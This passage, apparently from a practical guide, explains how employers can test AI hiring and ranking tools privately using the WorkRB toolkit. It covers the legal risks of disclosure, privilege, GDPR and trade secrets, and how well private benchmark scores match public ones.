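CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that the plaintiffs can also demand records from Workday's customers, because Workday's contract makes each customer the owner of its own content. Some of these employers replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. The judge encouraged both sides to resolve this. Such records matter because members of the age group have to show that Workday's software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did.

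Documents that a court orders a company to produce do not automatically become public. A judge can issue a protective order that lets the other side's lawyers and experts read confidential material for the case but not pass it on. Privilege gives more protection because the other side never sees the material.

### Does the risk of disclosure discourage testing?

A company that finds bias in its own tool creates evidence that an opponent could seek in a future lawsuit, so it may be tempted not to test. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The New York employers that gave up AI tools illustrate a different effect, in which a disclosure law discourages use rather than testing. The *Mobley* ruling has made it easier to test in private, at least for companies that can afford to have lawyers design the test.

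This protection is hard to keep for an evaluation that a company wants to share. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep privileged tests separate from those they run to comply with regulations, and warns that routine compliance testing is unlikely to qualify for privilege. A New York bias audit is therefore unlikely to be privileged, even apart from its published summary. A test meant for a joint study is also unlikely to qualify, because its purpose is not legal advice and other people will see the results.

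Documented testing can also help an employer defend itself. An employer accused of disparate impact has to show that its criteria are job-related, and evidence that a tool's scores match competent assessments of the work would support that. In California, a good test can also count in the employer's favour. But an employer that tells the court its tests found no bias risks having to hand over the data behind those tests.

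The employer should therefore decide what a test is for before running it. If it may want to rely on the result later, it should choose data and methods it would be willing to show an opponent's expert, and record every change it makes in response to the results. If it wants confidential legal advice on a suspected fault, its lawyers need to shape the test from the start, because bringing them in after the scores are known is unlikely to make an ordinary test privileged.

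## Building a private test on a public framework

A company can use WorkRB, the open testing toolkit, to run its private data through the same code that others use on public data. If it writes its own software instead, outsiders won't know exactly how it calculated the scores.

### What WorkRB contains

De Lange and colleagues described the WorkRB toolkit in April 2026. They work at universities, a world association of public employment services, and three companies: TechWolf, Avature and Malt. TechWolf built several of the models that come with the toolkit, so it helps run a test of its own models. The code and public data are open, so a rival can at least check for favouritism.

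In each of the thirteen tasks, the model receives a query and ranks a list of possible answers, called targets. The tasks fall into seven groups.

| Group | Tasks | Query | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation-to-skill recommendation | 1 | An occupation | Skills |
| Skill-to-occupation recommendation | 1 | A skill | Occupations |
| Similar item recommendation | 2 | A job title or skill | Other job titles or skills |
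| Candidate recommendation | 2 | A project description or search query | 4,019 freelancer profiles |
| Job normalisation | 2 | A job title in free text, or an entry from a national list | Standard occupations |
| Skill normalisation | 2 | A skill in free text, or an entry from a national list | Standard skills |
| Skill extraction | 3 | A sentence from a job advertisement | Standard skills |

Most of the targets come from open lists, mainly ESCO, which is available in up to 28 languages. Others include O*NET (the US Department of Labor's list of occupations) and several national lists. So much of WorkRB can be public because these lists describe jobs and skills rather than people. Only the two candidate tasks rank anything like a CV, and they use Malt's invented freelancers. An employer testing how a tool ranks applicants for store-manager jobs has to add its own task.

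A "WorkRB score" means little without a version number because the set of tasks keeps changing. In November 2025 De Lange and colleagues listed eight tasks. Their paper describes version 0.5.1, which came out on 13 March 2026 according to *Recent updates for workrb* (2026), a feed from PyPI, the site that distributes the software. For version 0.6.0, they list nineteen ranking tasks and one classification task.

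### Adding a private task

Suppose the supermarket chain wants to use WorkRB for its comparison of three ranking tools. It has 1,200 edited applications for 20 store-manager vacancies, each with a label from the two recruiters. A programmer would

1. write a new task that inherits from the toolkit's `RankingTask` class, which means that it reuses the existing code for ranking and scoring;
2. fill in the function `load_dataset()` so that it reads the job descriptions, CVs and labels from the chain's own server;
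3. register the task with a one-line tag, `@register_task()`, so that the toolkit can find it;
4. connect each ranking tool through a similar class for models, `ModelInterface`;
5. run the three tools and some of the toolkit's own models on the private task, with the standard metrics.

The chain can also run the same models on the public tasks, which lets it compare the private task with the public benchmark.

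In the second step, the chain can load the 20 vacancies as one dataset or as 20 separate ones. Every query in a dataset has the same targets, so with a single dataset each tool would rank all 1,200 people for every vacancy, including people who applied to a different shop. The recruiters judged applicants only for the vacancy they applied for, so the toolkit would count everyone else as unsuitable. The chain can avoid this by making each vacancy a separate dataset with its own applicants, because a task can contain several datasets.

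### What leaves the organisation

None of these steps requires the chain to send data to anyone. It downloads the toolkit, the public data and the open models, and can do everything else on its own servers. As a precaution, it could disconnect the test machine from the internet after the download. It can then share its average scores, and the task code if no real examples remain in it.

The output files need more care because they identify each dataset by name. By default, the toolkit saves a file of results, a checkpoint for resuming an interrupted run and a copy of the settings. A dataset name like "Ghent-North-manager" would connect a score to one shop's hiring. Naming datasets with neutral codes avoids this.

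The `save_rankings=True` setting, which is off by default, carries a greater risk. It stores the model's score for every pair of query and target, so that the company can calculate a new metric later without running the model again. Each file also includes the full text of the first and last query and the first and last target, which the toolkit uses to check that the dataset hasn't changed. With one dataset per vacancy, the chain's files would contain up to 40 complete CVs. Anyone who sent such a file to a university, thinking it contained only scores, would be disclosing personal data. A company that uses this setting should remove those four texts from any copy it shares, and treat the remaining scores as per-item outputs about real people.

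### Average precision

WorkRB can calculate nDCG, but its paper reports mean average precision (MAP). To get the average precision for one query, go down the ranking and stop at each relevant item. At each stop, divide the number of relevant items so far by the rank. Then take the average over all R relevant items:

AP = (1/R) × the sum of (relevant items in the first k places) / k, for each rank k that holds a relevant item

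Suppose a vacancy has two suitable applicants and a tool ranks them first and fourth. The precision is 1/1 at the first stop and 2/4 at the second, so

AP = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75

MAP is the mean of these values over all queries, and De Lange and colleagues multiply it by 100. The choice of metric changes the score even in this small example, where nDCG@10 for the same ranking is 0.88.

Average precision is sensitive to missing labels. If the recruiters overlooked that the person in second place was also suitable, the tool would score 0.75 instead of the correct value of (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or 0.92.

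### Why a score of 40 can be poor

A model that puts the targets in random order scores 8.2 on WorkRB's candidate recommendation and 0.3 on job normalisation. The gap comes from how common the relevant items are. For N targets, of which R are relevant, a random order has an expected average precision of

[H + (N − H) × (R − 1) / (N − 1)] / N, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

One of the job normalisation tasks has 2,942 English targets and a single right answer, so its random score is 0.0029, or 0.3 on WorkRB's scale. A random score of 8.2 on 4,019 profiles suggests that about one profile in twelve counts as relevant.

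A private task can have a much higher random score. If 15 of the 60 applicants for a vacancy are suitable, a random order will score about 30 on average, so a tool that scores 35 is barely better than random. By contrast, the multilingual model JobBERT-v3 scores 25.6 on job normalisation, which is at least 70 times the random score for that task. If the chain ranked all 1,200 people for the vacancy and still counted only those 15 as suitable, the random score would fall to about 2.

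The chain should therefore run the random model on its own task and report its score beside the others. It should also run BM25, an older search method that matches words. BM25 scores 47.4 on skill normalisation but only 2.5 on job normalisation, so a model can score well on the first task partly by spotting shared words. If BM25 does nearly as well as an expensive tool on the chain's vacancies, the tool adds little.

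### Why a private score should not enter the public average

WorkRB averages in stages, from datasets to languages, tasks, groups and finally the whole benchmark. Each group has the same weight in the average for ranking tasks, whatever its size. ConTeXTMatch, a skill-matching model, gets these English scores for the seven groups:

(14.6 + 32.2 + 31.8 + 54.5 + 36.7 + 86.8 + 46.7) / 7 = 43.3

If the chain adds its own task as an eighth group and the model scores 20 on it, the mean becomes

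(303.3 + 20) / 8 = 40.4

The 40.4 is the average of a different benchmark, which only the chain can run, so it cannot be compared with published WorkRB scores and does not mean the model has become worse.

The result also depends on which group the chain puts its task in. If it adds the task to the existing candidate group, that group's mean falls from 54.5 to 43.0 and the overall mean falls to 41.7. The private task can change the order of models too. JobBERT-v2 has a lower public mean (41.8) than ConTeXTMatch, but it would rank higher if it scored more than 30.9 on the private group, where ConTeXTMatch scored 20.

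It is safer to run the public and private tasks separately and save them in different folders. The toolkit lets users add tasks to a saved run but not remove them, so a company that mixes the two may have to start again to get an average for the public tasks alone.

### The record of test conditions

A score can also change even when the task looks the same. The company should fix the test conditions before comparing models, and record them with the WorkRB version and the metric.

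**Label definition.** *Grading the Unannotated* (Veys, Gasco and Decorte, 2026) describes a 2026 competition on WorkRB that provides the best evidence of how much label definitions matter. Competitors had to rank ESCO skills for queries that included sentences from job advertisements. The original labels marked a few skills as correct for each sentence and all others as equally wrong. The organisers replaced these labels with five grades, which the competition page defines as correct (4), strongly relevant (3), adjacent (2), plausible (1) and nonsense (0) (TechWolf, *RecSys-HR 2026*, 2026).

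The order of the best systems changed under the new grades. The winner would have come twelfth by MAP on the old labels, and the leader by that measure came sixteenth in the new ranking. Among the top twelve teams, the two orderings were almost unrelated. Some systems had found the few marked skills but ranked irrelevant ones around them, such as "computational fluid dynamics" for a sentence that mentioned Microsoft Dynamics. The organisers also changed the metric to nDCG@100, so the labels are not the only cause. Some reshuffling was also likely because the leading teams' scores were so close, with only 0.003 between sixth and eleventh place.

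A language model produced the labels by answering up to four yes-or-no questions about each pair. A human expert who had not seen the model's grades then graded a sample of 280 pairs. With grades 3 and 4 treated as one, the expert gave the same grade as the model 59% of the time and was within one grade 90% of the time. When they differed, the model's grade was usually more generous. A company that uses a model to label CVs should run a similar check and record the result.

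When WorkRB calculates MAP, it counts any grade above zero as relevant by default. If the chain's recruiters gave 1 to someone who lacks a required qualification but has related experience, MAP would count that person as suitable. Veys and colleagues recommend counting only grades of 2 or more on their own scale.

**Candidate pool.** The record should state which candidates were in the pool and which of them got a label. In the competition, a search model first picked 2,000 skills per query, and the judge graded only those. The rest got zero, unless the original labels marked them as correct. The search model left out 3.4% of the skills originally marked as correct. For one query containing "java", it ranked the Java programming skill 3,681st.

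The record should state which version of the skill list the test uses. WorkRB's extraction tasks use the 13,891 skills in ESCO 1.1.0, but other tasks have 13,939. The record should also state whether a judge saw only the skills' names or their descriptions too. ESCO's "guide staff" sounds like general management, but its description restricts it to informing a team about rules on grants. The competition's judge read the descriptions and never gave that skill more than a 2.

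**Language.** By default, WorkRB leaves out datasets in which the queries and targets are in different languages. A Belgian employer that matches Dutch job descriptions with French CVs could get an average that excludes those vacancies and not notice.

**Prompt.** The competition's eleventh-placed team did no training and used a commercial language model to reorder its results. It tried about 30 versions of the instructions for its search model. In one version, half of the instruction alone raised the validation score by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than the 0.035 between first and eleventh place. A record that gives only the model's name omits the prompt, one of the largest influences on the result.

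The record needs the exact model version, the date and the settings, because a supplier can change a hosted model without changing its product name. The name of a downloadable model can also be ambiguous. ConTeXTMatch scored 0.607 in the competition as released, and 0.620 after the organisers retrained it with the same method and data but a better schedule.

**Data split.** The company should set aside some vacancies for adjusting prompts and use the others only for the final score. The competition's rules banned the old public labels, but Veys and colleagues removed 61 of 218 scored submissions because their rankings showed signs of those labels. In 57 of them, the skills in the public answers ranked above every equally good skill missing from those answers, on every query in four datasets. A private test prevents this kind of leak, but it doesn't stop an employee from adjusting a prompt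 until the test score improves.

The chain's record might look like this:

| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label definition | Meets every stated requirement, yes or no; two recruiters judged the edited CVs and discussed disagreements |
| Candidate pool | Everyone who applied for the vacancy, except people who objected; all have labels |
| List version | No list for the private task; ESCO 1.1.0 for public skill extraction |
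| Language | German job descriptions and CVs |
| Prompt | Full text in the test folder, unchanged after the first final run |
| Model version | Release number, date and settings for each tool |
| Data split | 4 vacancies for adjustments, 16 for the final score |
| Scoring | WorkRB 0.6.0, MAP; random model and BM25 on the same vacancies |

WorkRB expects a score for every target, but language models sometimes leave candidates out, as in EHR-Bench. The chain should also record the score its software gives a missing candidate.

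### Sending test items to a hosted model

The chain's tools run on its own servers, but many language models are available only over the internet. A programmer can connect one to WorkRB in a few lines of code, and the test will then send every job description and CV to the model's supplier. Under the GDPR this is a disclosure, whatever happens to the scores afterwards. One of the stronger competition entries made about 11,000 calls to commercial models. Those calls sent sentences from job advertisements, but in a test using CVs, each call could send someone's career history.

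If the supplier handles the CVs only on the employer's instructions, it is a processor, and Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract. The contract must limit the supplier to those instructions, impose confidentiality and security, regulate subcontracting, and require the supplier to delete or return the data when the work ends. The employer needs this contract even if it sends pseudonymised CVs. If the test uses ethnicity or health data under Article 4a, the strict reading of that article rules out an outside supplier.

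The employer also needs to check how long the supplier keeps the prompts and answers, because the employer's own deletion date is of little use if copies remain elsewhere. According to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026), Anthropic offers qualifying business customers a licence under which it stores no inputs or outputs except to comply with the law or combat misuse. Its "zero data retention" terms still allow it to keep some information for abuse monitoring. The employer should include such exceptions in its impact assessment and not describe the arrangement as storing nothing.

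A supplier that trains its own models on the CVs is no longer only a processor, so the employer needs a legal basis for giving it the data. Training on the CVs may also contaminate the test for later models. People may read the material too. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that humans were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. This is a good reason to keep staff from pasting test CVs into personal accounts, but it is not evidence about business contracts with different terms.

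If the supplier or its subcontractors are outside the European Economic Area (EEA), the GDPR's rules on transfers also apply. Access by a support engineer outside the EEA can count as a transfer even if the server is in Frankfurt. The employer can rely on a European Commission decision that the country protects data adequately, if one covers the supplier. Otherwise it will usually need the Commission's standard contract clauses and an assessment of whether the other country's laws would undermine them.

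A local model avoids both the outside processor and the transfer, and it doesn't have to be small. Veys and colleagues ran their main judge, an open model with 80 billion parameters, on a single desktop machine (an Nvidia DGX Spark) and used it to grade about 4.3 million pairs. The two best teams in the competition reordered their results with models they had fine-tuned themselves, and finished ahead of the team that relied on a hosted model. Hosting is hard to avoid when the product under test is itself a hosted model, which gives the employer even more reason to start with invented CVs.

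### Trade secrets and other people's work

A test may be unsafe to share even after all personal information has been removed, because it can reveal trade secrets. Job descriptions can reveal that a company plans to open a new laboratory, and a marking guide can reveal how it identifies good sales staff. EU law protects such information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US law is similar. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* notes that companies lose protection if they do not take reasonable measures to keep information secret. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) says that protection can extend to material that a machine helped to produce, so a company could claim it for labels from a judge model.

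An early American ruling shows how using an AI service can affect that protection. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, accused OpenAI of taking methods for developing AI that she had worked out in ChatGPT. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that she had shared them voluntarily and had not claimed to have taken any measures to keep them secret. Its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* dismissed the case with prejudice, so she cannot bring the same claims again.

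In *United States v. Heppner*, a judge in New York applied similar reasoning to legal privilege. A defendant had used Anthropic's Claude to analyse his legal position. The judge ruled that about 31 documents from those exchanges were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and disclose them to others. McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn’t Privileged* (2026) notes that the opinion does not address a secure business tool used at a lawyer's direction. A company that wants to keep a bias test privileged, as Workday did, should still avoid putting it into consumer chatbots.

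Both decisions come from trial courts and concern individuals on ordinary user terms, so they offer little guidance on an employer with a negotiated contract. IPWatchdog thinks a business licence resembles a confidentiality agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure, but doubts that the licence alone would be enough. Courts would probably also ask who had access, what the company allowed staff to enter and whether it trained them.

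A company can decide to risk its own secrets, but test material often contains someone else's. A recruitment agency's files include clients' salary limits and their reasons for replacing a manager. The agency's contracts may forbid using these files for anything except filling the vacancy, even on its own computers. The agency should check those contracts before it builds a test. If they are unclear, it should ask the client or leave the files out.

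OpenAI faced this problem when it collected real work for its own tests. WIRED first reported the project in January 2026 from internal documents, and *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarises that report. Working with the data firm Handshake AI, OpenAI asked contractors to upload work from current or previous jobs. Each example was to include the request from a manager or colleague and the file the contractor produced in response. OpenAI also accepted invented examples if they were realistic. It wanted to compare its models with human professionals on the same tasks.

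OpenAI told contractors to remove personal and confidential information first, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool for doing so. This leaves contractors to judge what a former employer would consider secret. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that OpenAI was putting itself "at great risk" by relying on that judgement. Contractors may be at risk too, because even sharing a cleaned file can break a confidentiality agreement, and the former employer may own the work. According to Abdullahi, OpenAI also considered buying data from companies that had closed, but dropped the idea over doubts that all the personal information could be removed.

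An HR department could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If it asks new recruiters to bring good examples of candidate reports from their last agency, it may be collecting a competitor's secrets. It would do better to ask them to write new examples from invented facts. These may be less realistic, but the department can show where they came from and may be able to share them.

### Does an open framework help with compliance?

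De Lange and colleagues argue that open benchmarks support legal compliance because outsiders can verify results and repeat audits. They say the European Commission encourages benchmarks for this reason. Under Article 15(2) of the AI Act, however, the Commission encourages them to help work out how to measure accuracy and robustness. WorkRB is not a harmonised standard, so using it creates no presumption of compliance.

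The argument is sound for the public tasks, because anyone can download the data, run a released model and check the published score. It is weaker for private tasks. Suppose the chain announces that a tool scored 52 on its store-manager task under WorkRB 0.6.0, against 30 for a random order. Readers know the formula, the default settings and how the toolkit averaged the vacancies, and can tell that another employer's MAP came from the same method. But they cannot tell whether the recruiters labelled the CVs sensibly, whether the chain dropped a vacancy on which its preferred tool did badly, or how many prompts it tried. Unless the chain lets someone outside run or inspect the test, readers have to take its word for the score.

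Shared code still helps a provider avoid scoring errors of its own, and the provider can include the saved settings and results, along with the record of test conditions, in the technical file that Article 11 requires. The file would also need other tests, because WorkRB's standard metrics do not include selection rates by sex or ethnicity. A tool could get a high MAP while rejecting most of the suitable women. De Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics have difficulty capturing risks to dignity, autonomy and non-discrimination, and that a legal assessment has to draw on other disciplines.

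## Comparing private scores with public ones

Suppose a ranking tool scores 52 on the supermarket chain's private task and 60 on a public benchmark. Saying that the two tests "agree" could mean that the scores are at about the same level, that both tests rank competing models in the same order, or that both predict how well the people hired will do their jobs. These claims are separate, because two tests can rank ten models in the same order even when their scores are 30 points apart and neither score predicts job performance.

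### Level, order and results at work

An employer who relies on the level of a public score expects a tool that scores 60 on a public benchmark to score about 60 on its own applicants. This is reasonable only if both tests use the same metric and have similar candidate pools, labels and proportions of suitable people. Close scores on both tests, on each task and for every model tried, would support that expectation.

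The ranking of models is often enough for choosing a product. To check whether the private task and the public benchmark give the same ranking, the employer needs models that have been run on both. The scores can differ as long as the model that does better on one test also does better on the other.

A claim about how well hires perform at work needs information from after the hiring decision. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, argue that a score is evidence only about what the scoring checks. They read the test code for 25 public software tasks and found that for 13 of them, output with wrong data, such as made-up records, could pass every test. Ranking metrics similarly check only whether a tool agrees with the labels. If the labels come from recruiters who overvalue impressive job titles, a tool that does the same will score well.

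To test whether scores are linked to job performance, the chain could score applicants without showing recruiters the results, then compare the scores with managers' ratings of the new staff a year later. If the true correlation were 0.3, the chain would need about 85 hires for an 80% chance of detecting it, but it has only 20 vacancies. It would also learn nothing about how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The labels in EHR-Bench stop at the final interview, so the benchmark provides evidence only about level and order.

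### EHR-Bench on public and private data

Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison in recruitment so far. They used an internal recruitment dataset to guide the task definitions, list of occupations, output formats and scoring. They built 8,336 public items from job advertisements, competition data and invented CVs, and tested twelve models on them. They then tested five of the twelve on the internal data: DeepSeek v4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi-2.6, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-max.

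The twelve tasks belong to six capabilities, which have equal weight in the overall score. The table gives the range of the five models' scores and two measures of how well the rankings match.

| Capability | Public scores | Private scores | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 50–55 | 48–53 | 0.60 | 7 of 10 |
| Extraction | 88–92 | 91–93 | 0.70 | 8 of 10 |
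| Classification | 66–72 | 68–71 | 0.40 | 7 of 10 |
| Retrieval | 59–62 | 73–78 | 0.60 | 7 of 10 |
| Similarity | 76–82 | 64–68 | 0.20 | 6 of 10 |
| Ranking | 78–84 | 63–65 | 0.90 | 9 of 10 |
| Overall | 71–74 | 69–70 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 |

The models come in the same overall order on the private and public data. Their overall scores are also close, only 2.4 to 3.8 points lower on the private data, but mostly because large differences between tasks cancel out. The models scored 13 to 17 points higher on private retrieval than on public retrieval, and 15 to 19 points lower on private ranking than on public ranking, so an employer relying on the public ranking score would have expected much better results than it got.

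The models' ranking is also less stable than the overall result suggests. Comparing every pair of the five models on each of the twelve tasks gives 120 comparisons. The same model scored higher on both the private and public tests in 78 of them, where chance would give about 60. Different models scored higher in 40, and the other two were ties on the public tests.

Public rankings may mislead employers most on person–job fit, the task of judging whether a given person suits a given job. DeepSeek v4-Pro came last on both the public and private tests, but the order of the other four models was reversed. GLM-5.2 led in public with 70.9 and scored 62.6 in private, while Qwen3.8-max scored 68.0 in public and led the five in private with 65.8. The public leader therefore scored about three points below the best of the five on the private test. The public ranking also left out the company's own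 system, which did best on the private task with 74.3, though its overall score on the private data was the lowest, at 63.8.

### What five models can prove

The correlations in the table are Spearman rank correlations. Rank the models on each test, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and calculate

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and there are no ties. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0. Epoch AI, a research group that compares benchmarks this way, prefers ranks to scores because the relationship between two benchmarks is unlikely to be a straight line, especially once models approach the top of one of them.

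For five models, n × (n² − 1) is 120. If two neighbours swap places, each has moved by one, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × (1 + 1) / 120 = 0.90

EHR-Bench's ranking tasks show this result. On similarity, four of the five models moved by two places, so the squared rank differences sum to 16 and Spearman's ρ is 0.20.

Five models can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so a random order has a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly. The chance of a rank correlation of at least 0.90 is 5 in 120, or about 4%. The chance of at least 0.60 is 21 in 120, or 17.5%, so the figures for generation and retrieval could easily be due to chance.

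The 1 in 120 chance makes luck an unlikely explanation for the overall match, but it does not measure how well the order would hold with other data. Yang and colleagues point out that it ignores uncertainty from the choice of records and from rerunning the models. On the private data, Qwen3.8-max leads GLM-5.2 by only 0.04 points, so a few different records could have swapped them and reduced the correlation to 0.90. The match does not depend on any single capability, since the correlation stayed between 0.90 and 1.00 when the researchers left out each one in turn.

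With so few models, a single model can change the result. Without DeepSeek v4-Pro, the correlation for person–job fit falls from 0.00 to −1.00. If two tests are unrelated, the standard error of the correlation is about 1 / √(n − 1), which is 0.50 for five models and 0.33 for ten. Even with fifteen it is 0.27, as *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes, which is small enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none but not much more. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which also compared five shared models, calls its correlations descriptive rather than significant.

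Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, studied more than 50 benchmarks and recommend comparing them on at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range of quality. They used Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite order. Between two popular chatbot benchmarks, it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models included. Agreement was lower among models of similar quality, and the benchmarks almost never had the same top three. Buyers usually choose among a few good products, where public rankings are least reliable.

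### Why the match may not carry over

Of the five models in EHR-Bench, one ranked second among the twelve models in the public ranking and the other four ranked eighth to eleventh. Having four models ranked so closely makes an exact match harder, which supports the finding. But the five were not a random sample. All of them come from Chinese developers, so the comparison leaves out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models that took three of the top four public places.

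A bigger concern is that Yang and colleagues designed the public test to resemble the private one. They chose occupations to approximate the internal mix, keeping only 161 of 735 CVs for one task. Job texts average 526 characters in the public test and 528 in the private one. Both tests use the same task definitions, scoring formulas and language model for grading written answers. If that model gives higher scores to a particular style, systems that use that style will benefit on both tests. A hospital with its own labels, pools and prompts has no reason to expect its private scores to agree as closely with public ones.

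The public and private data still differ under this design. Technology jobs make up 12.5% of the public job-classification items and 26.5% of the private ones, and the labels often record different events. For example, in the task of ranking jobs for a candidate, the public labels come from constructed matches and the private ones from real applications.

Tests of the same skill can rank models differently when their scoring rules differ. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both include rating software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. Across the same ten models, Kendall's tau between the benchmarks was only 0.29 for rating vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers. The benchmarks also had incompatible rules for extracting and marking answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives two more reasons for unstable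 rankings: models' scores on a test may be so close that tiny differences change their order, or two tests may measure different abilities. It tested 21 models as judges of other models' answers, and one ranked fifth on one benchmark and nineteenth on another.

Outsiders can recalculate EHR-Bench's correlations from the published private averages, but they can't check the private labels, look for duplicates or run a sixth model. Readers therefore have to trust the researchers for the private half of the comparison, and some of those researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.8-max. That model came second in both the private and public results, so there is no sign that the connection helped it.

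### Real hiring labels and constructed ones

The public part of EHR-Bench gives the strongest reason for caution when comparing score levels. The models scored 52 to 57 on fit labels from real behaviour, but 84 to 95 on constructed pairs. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fits a model accepts and the share of non-fits it rejects. The constructed pairs may be easier, the real labels may be noisier, or both.

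A short calculation shows how much noise would be necessary. Suppose a model judges 90% of pairs correctly and a share e of the labels is wrong at random. Its measured accuracy is

0.9 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × e = 0.9 − 0.8e

A result of 0.55 would require e to be 0.44. Labels that bad would be little better than coin tosses, so random errors alone are unlikely to explain the result.

The labels could also be measuring something other than fit. If they recorded fit, the wording of the CV and the job should overlap more in positive pairs than in negative ones. Yang and colleagues found that a positive pair had more wording in common than a negative one only 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The word-based classifier also did better without the CV, which suggests the same thing. However, Yang and colleagues say that the positive labels record judgements by HR staff who saw the same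 information as the models. If so, the staff may have applied criteria that the text doesn't mention. The median CV in this set has only about 155 characters, so it omits a lot about the candidate.

There is also good evidence that constructed items can be easy. When asked whether two jobs were similar, the models correctly rejected at least 99.5% of dissimilar pairs from different occupational categories, but only 5% to 23% of those from the same category. A model needs no skill in recruitment to tell a nurse's job from a lorry driver's. On the constructed task of ranking jobs for a candidate, simple word matching scored 89 out of 100.

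The private data suggest that real labels are difficult, but not impossible, to predict. On the company's own pass-or-fail assessments, the five general models scored 61 to 66 and the company's specialised system scored 74, so the specialised system used some information that the general models missed.

*RecruitBench*, a Stanford student project by Sood, found a similar gap. It used 1,594 pairs of CVs and jobs from 18 start-up vacancies to test how well systems could predict which candidates had reached an interview. The measure was AUC, the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen successful candidate a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Four ways of using the same language model scored between 0.62 and 0.69 on the real outcomes and between 0.94 and 0.98 on 26 synthetic CVs.

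Recruiters had already screened all the real candidates, so the obvious mismatches were gone. The synthetic set deliberately included some, such as CVs stuffed with keywords. Easier items therefore explain much of the gap in scores. Sood also accepts that company politics and recruiters' incentives influence who gets an interview, which adds noise. The four methods ranked in the same order on both sets, except that the bottom two swapped places. Four methods are too few to prove much, but the example shows that a constructed test with inflated scores can still help to choose between methods.

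An employer can separate the two causes by keeping the items fixed and changing only the labels. The chain could take 200 real pairs with recorded hiring outcomes and ask two recruiters who don't know the outcomes to judge fit from the CV. If a tool agrees with the recruiters much more often than with the outcomes, the recorded labels are the main problem. If it agrees poorly with both, and the recruiters agree with each other, the items are hard for the tool. If the recruiters disagree with each other, the CVs may not contain enough information for anyone to judge.

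### Benchmarks with public and private parts

Some developers publish part of a benchmark and keep the rest private, mainly to stop models from learning the answers. The two parts often differ in other ways too, so a difference in a model's scores on them may not be due to secrecy alone.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes a test from the automation company Zapier in which AI agents carry out office work across simulated applications. It has 100 public tasks in each of six fields, including HR, and more than 100 private ones, which are used for the public leaderboard. Models generated the tasks from the general shape of customers' workflows, without personal data, so keeping some tasks private protects the test rather than any employee. The developers deliberately made the private tasks harder. If an HR software firm's model scores 30% on the public tasks and 20% on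 the private ones, the gap could therefore reflect the extra difficulty rather than memorisation of the public tasks.

The benchmark also shows that models with similar overall scores can solve different tasks. In the April 2026 results, which are now out of date because of newer models, the two leading models solved 9.9% and 9.6% of the tasks, but the second failed 71% of the tasks that the first solved. An employer with one particular workflow would therefore need the results for that kind of task.

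The software engineering benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro* offers a closer parallel to confidential staff records. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) divided its 1,865 programming tasks into three sets. They published 731, held back 858 to check later whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones, and took 276 from code owned by 18 start-ups. They can't release the start-ups' code for legal reasons, but they publish models' scores on those tasks.

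A Scale AI paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the company-owned ones, while GPT-5 went from 41.8% to 15.7%. Both scores fell sharply, and the models' order reversed. But the company's *SWE-Bench Pro* web page gives GPT-5 only 23.3% on the public tasks, so different settings may explain much of the apparent fall. The page also reports that Claude Opus 4.1 went from 22.7% to 17.8%, a drop of only about five points. Anyone comparing public and private scores should first check that the test conditions were the same.

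Newer models still rank differently on public and company-owned code. According to the software vendor Morph, which copied Scale AI's leaderboards in September 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led on both sets but scored ten points lower on company-owned code. GPT-5.4, which had led the public set until that month, ranked fourth on company-owned code. The company-owned set is small, with margins of error of up to six points, and Scale AI tested the top four models with different software from the rest.

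In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited the public tasks and judged about 30% of them broken, for instance because a hidden test required something that wasn't in the instructions. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. It could audit the tasks because they were available, whereas faults in the company-owned set could go unnoticed for longer.

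Splitting a test at random into private and public parts makes their scores much easier to compare. If an employer writes 300 invented cases and publishes 100 chosen at random, the two parts should be about equally difficult. A model that later does much better on the public part has probably seen it or been tuned to it. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) published only 150 of the 1,490 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of professional computer work, and plan to move private tasks into the public set over time. They checked that the public tasks were representative of the whole, and any employer that publishes a sample of its test should do the same.

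### Linking scores through common items

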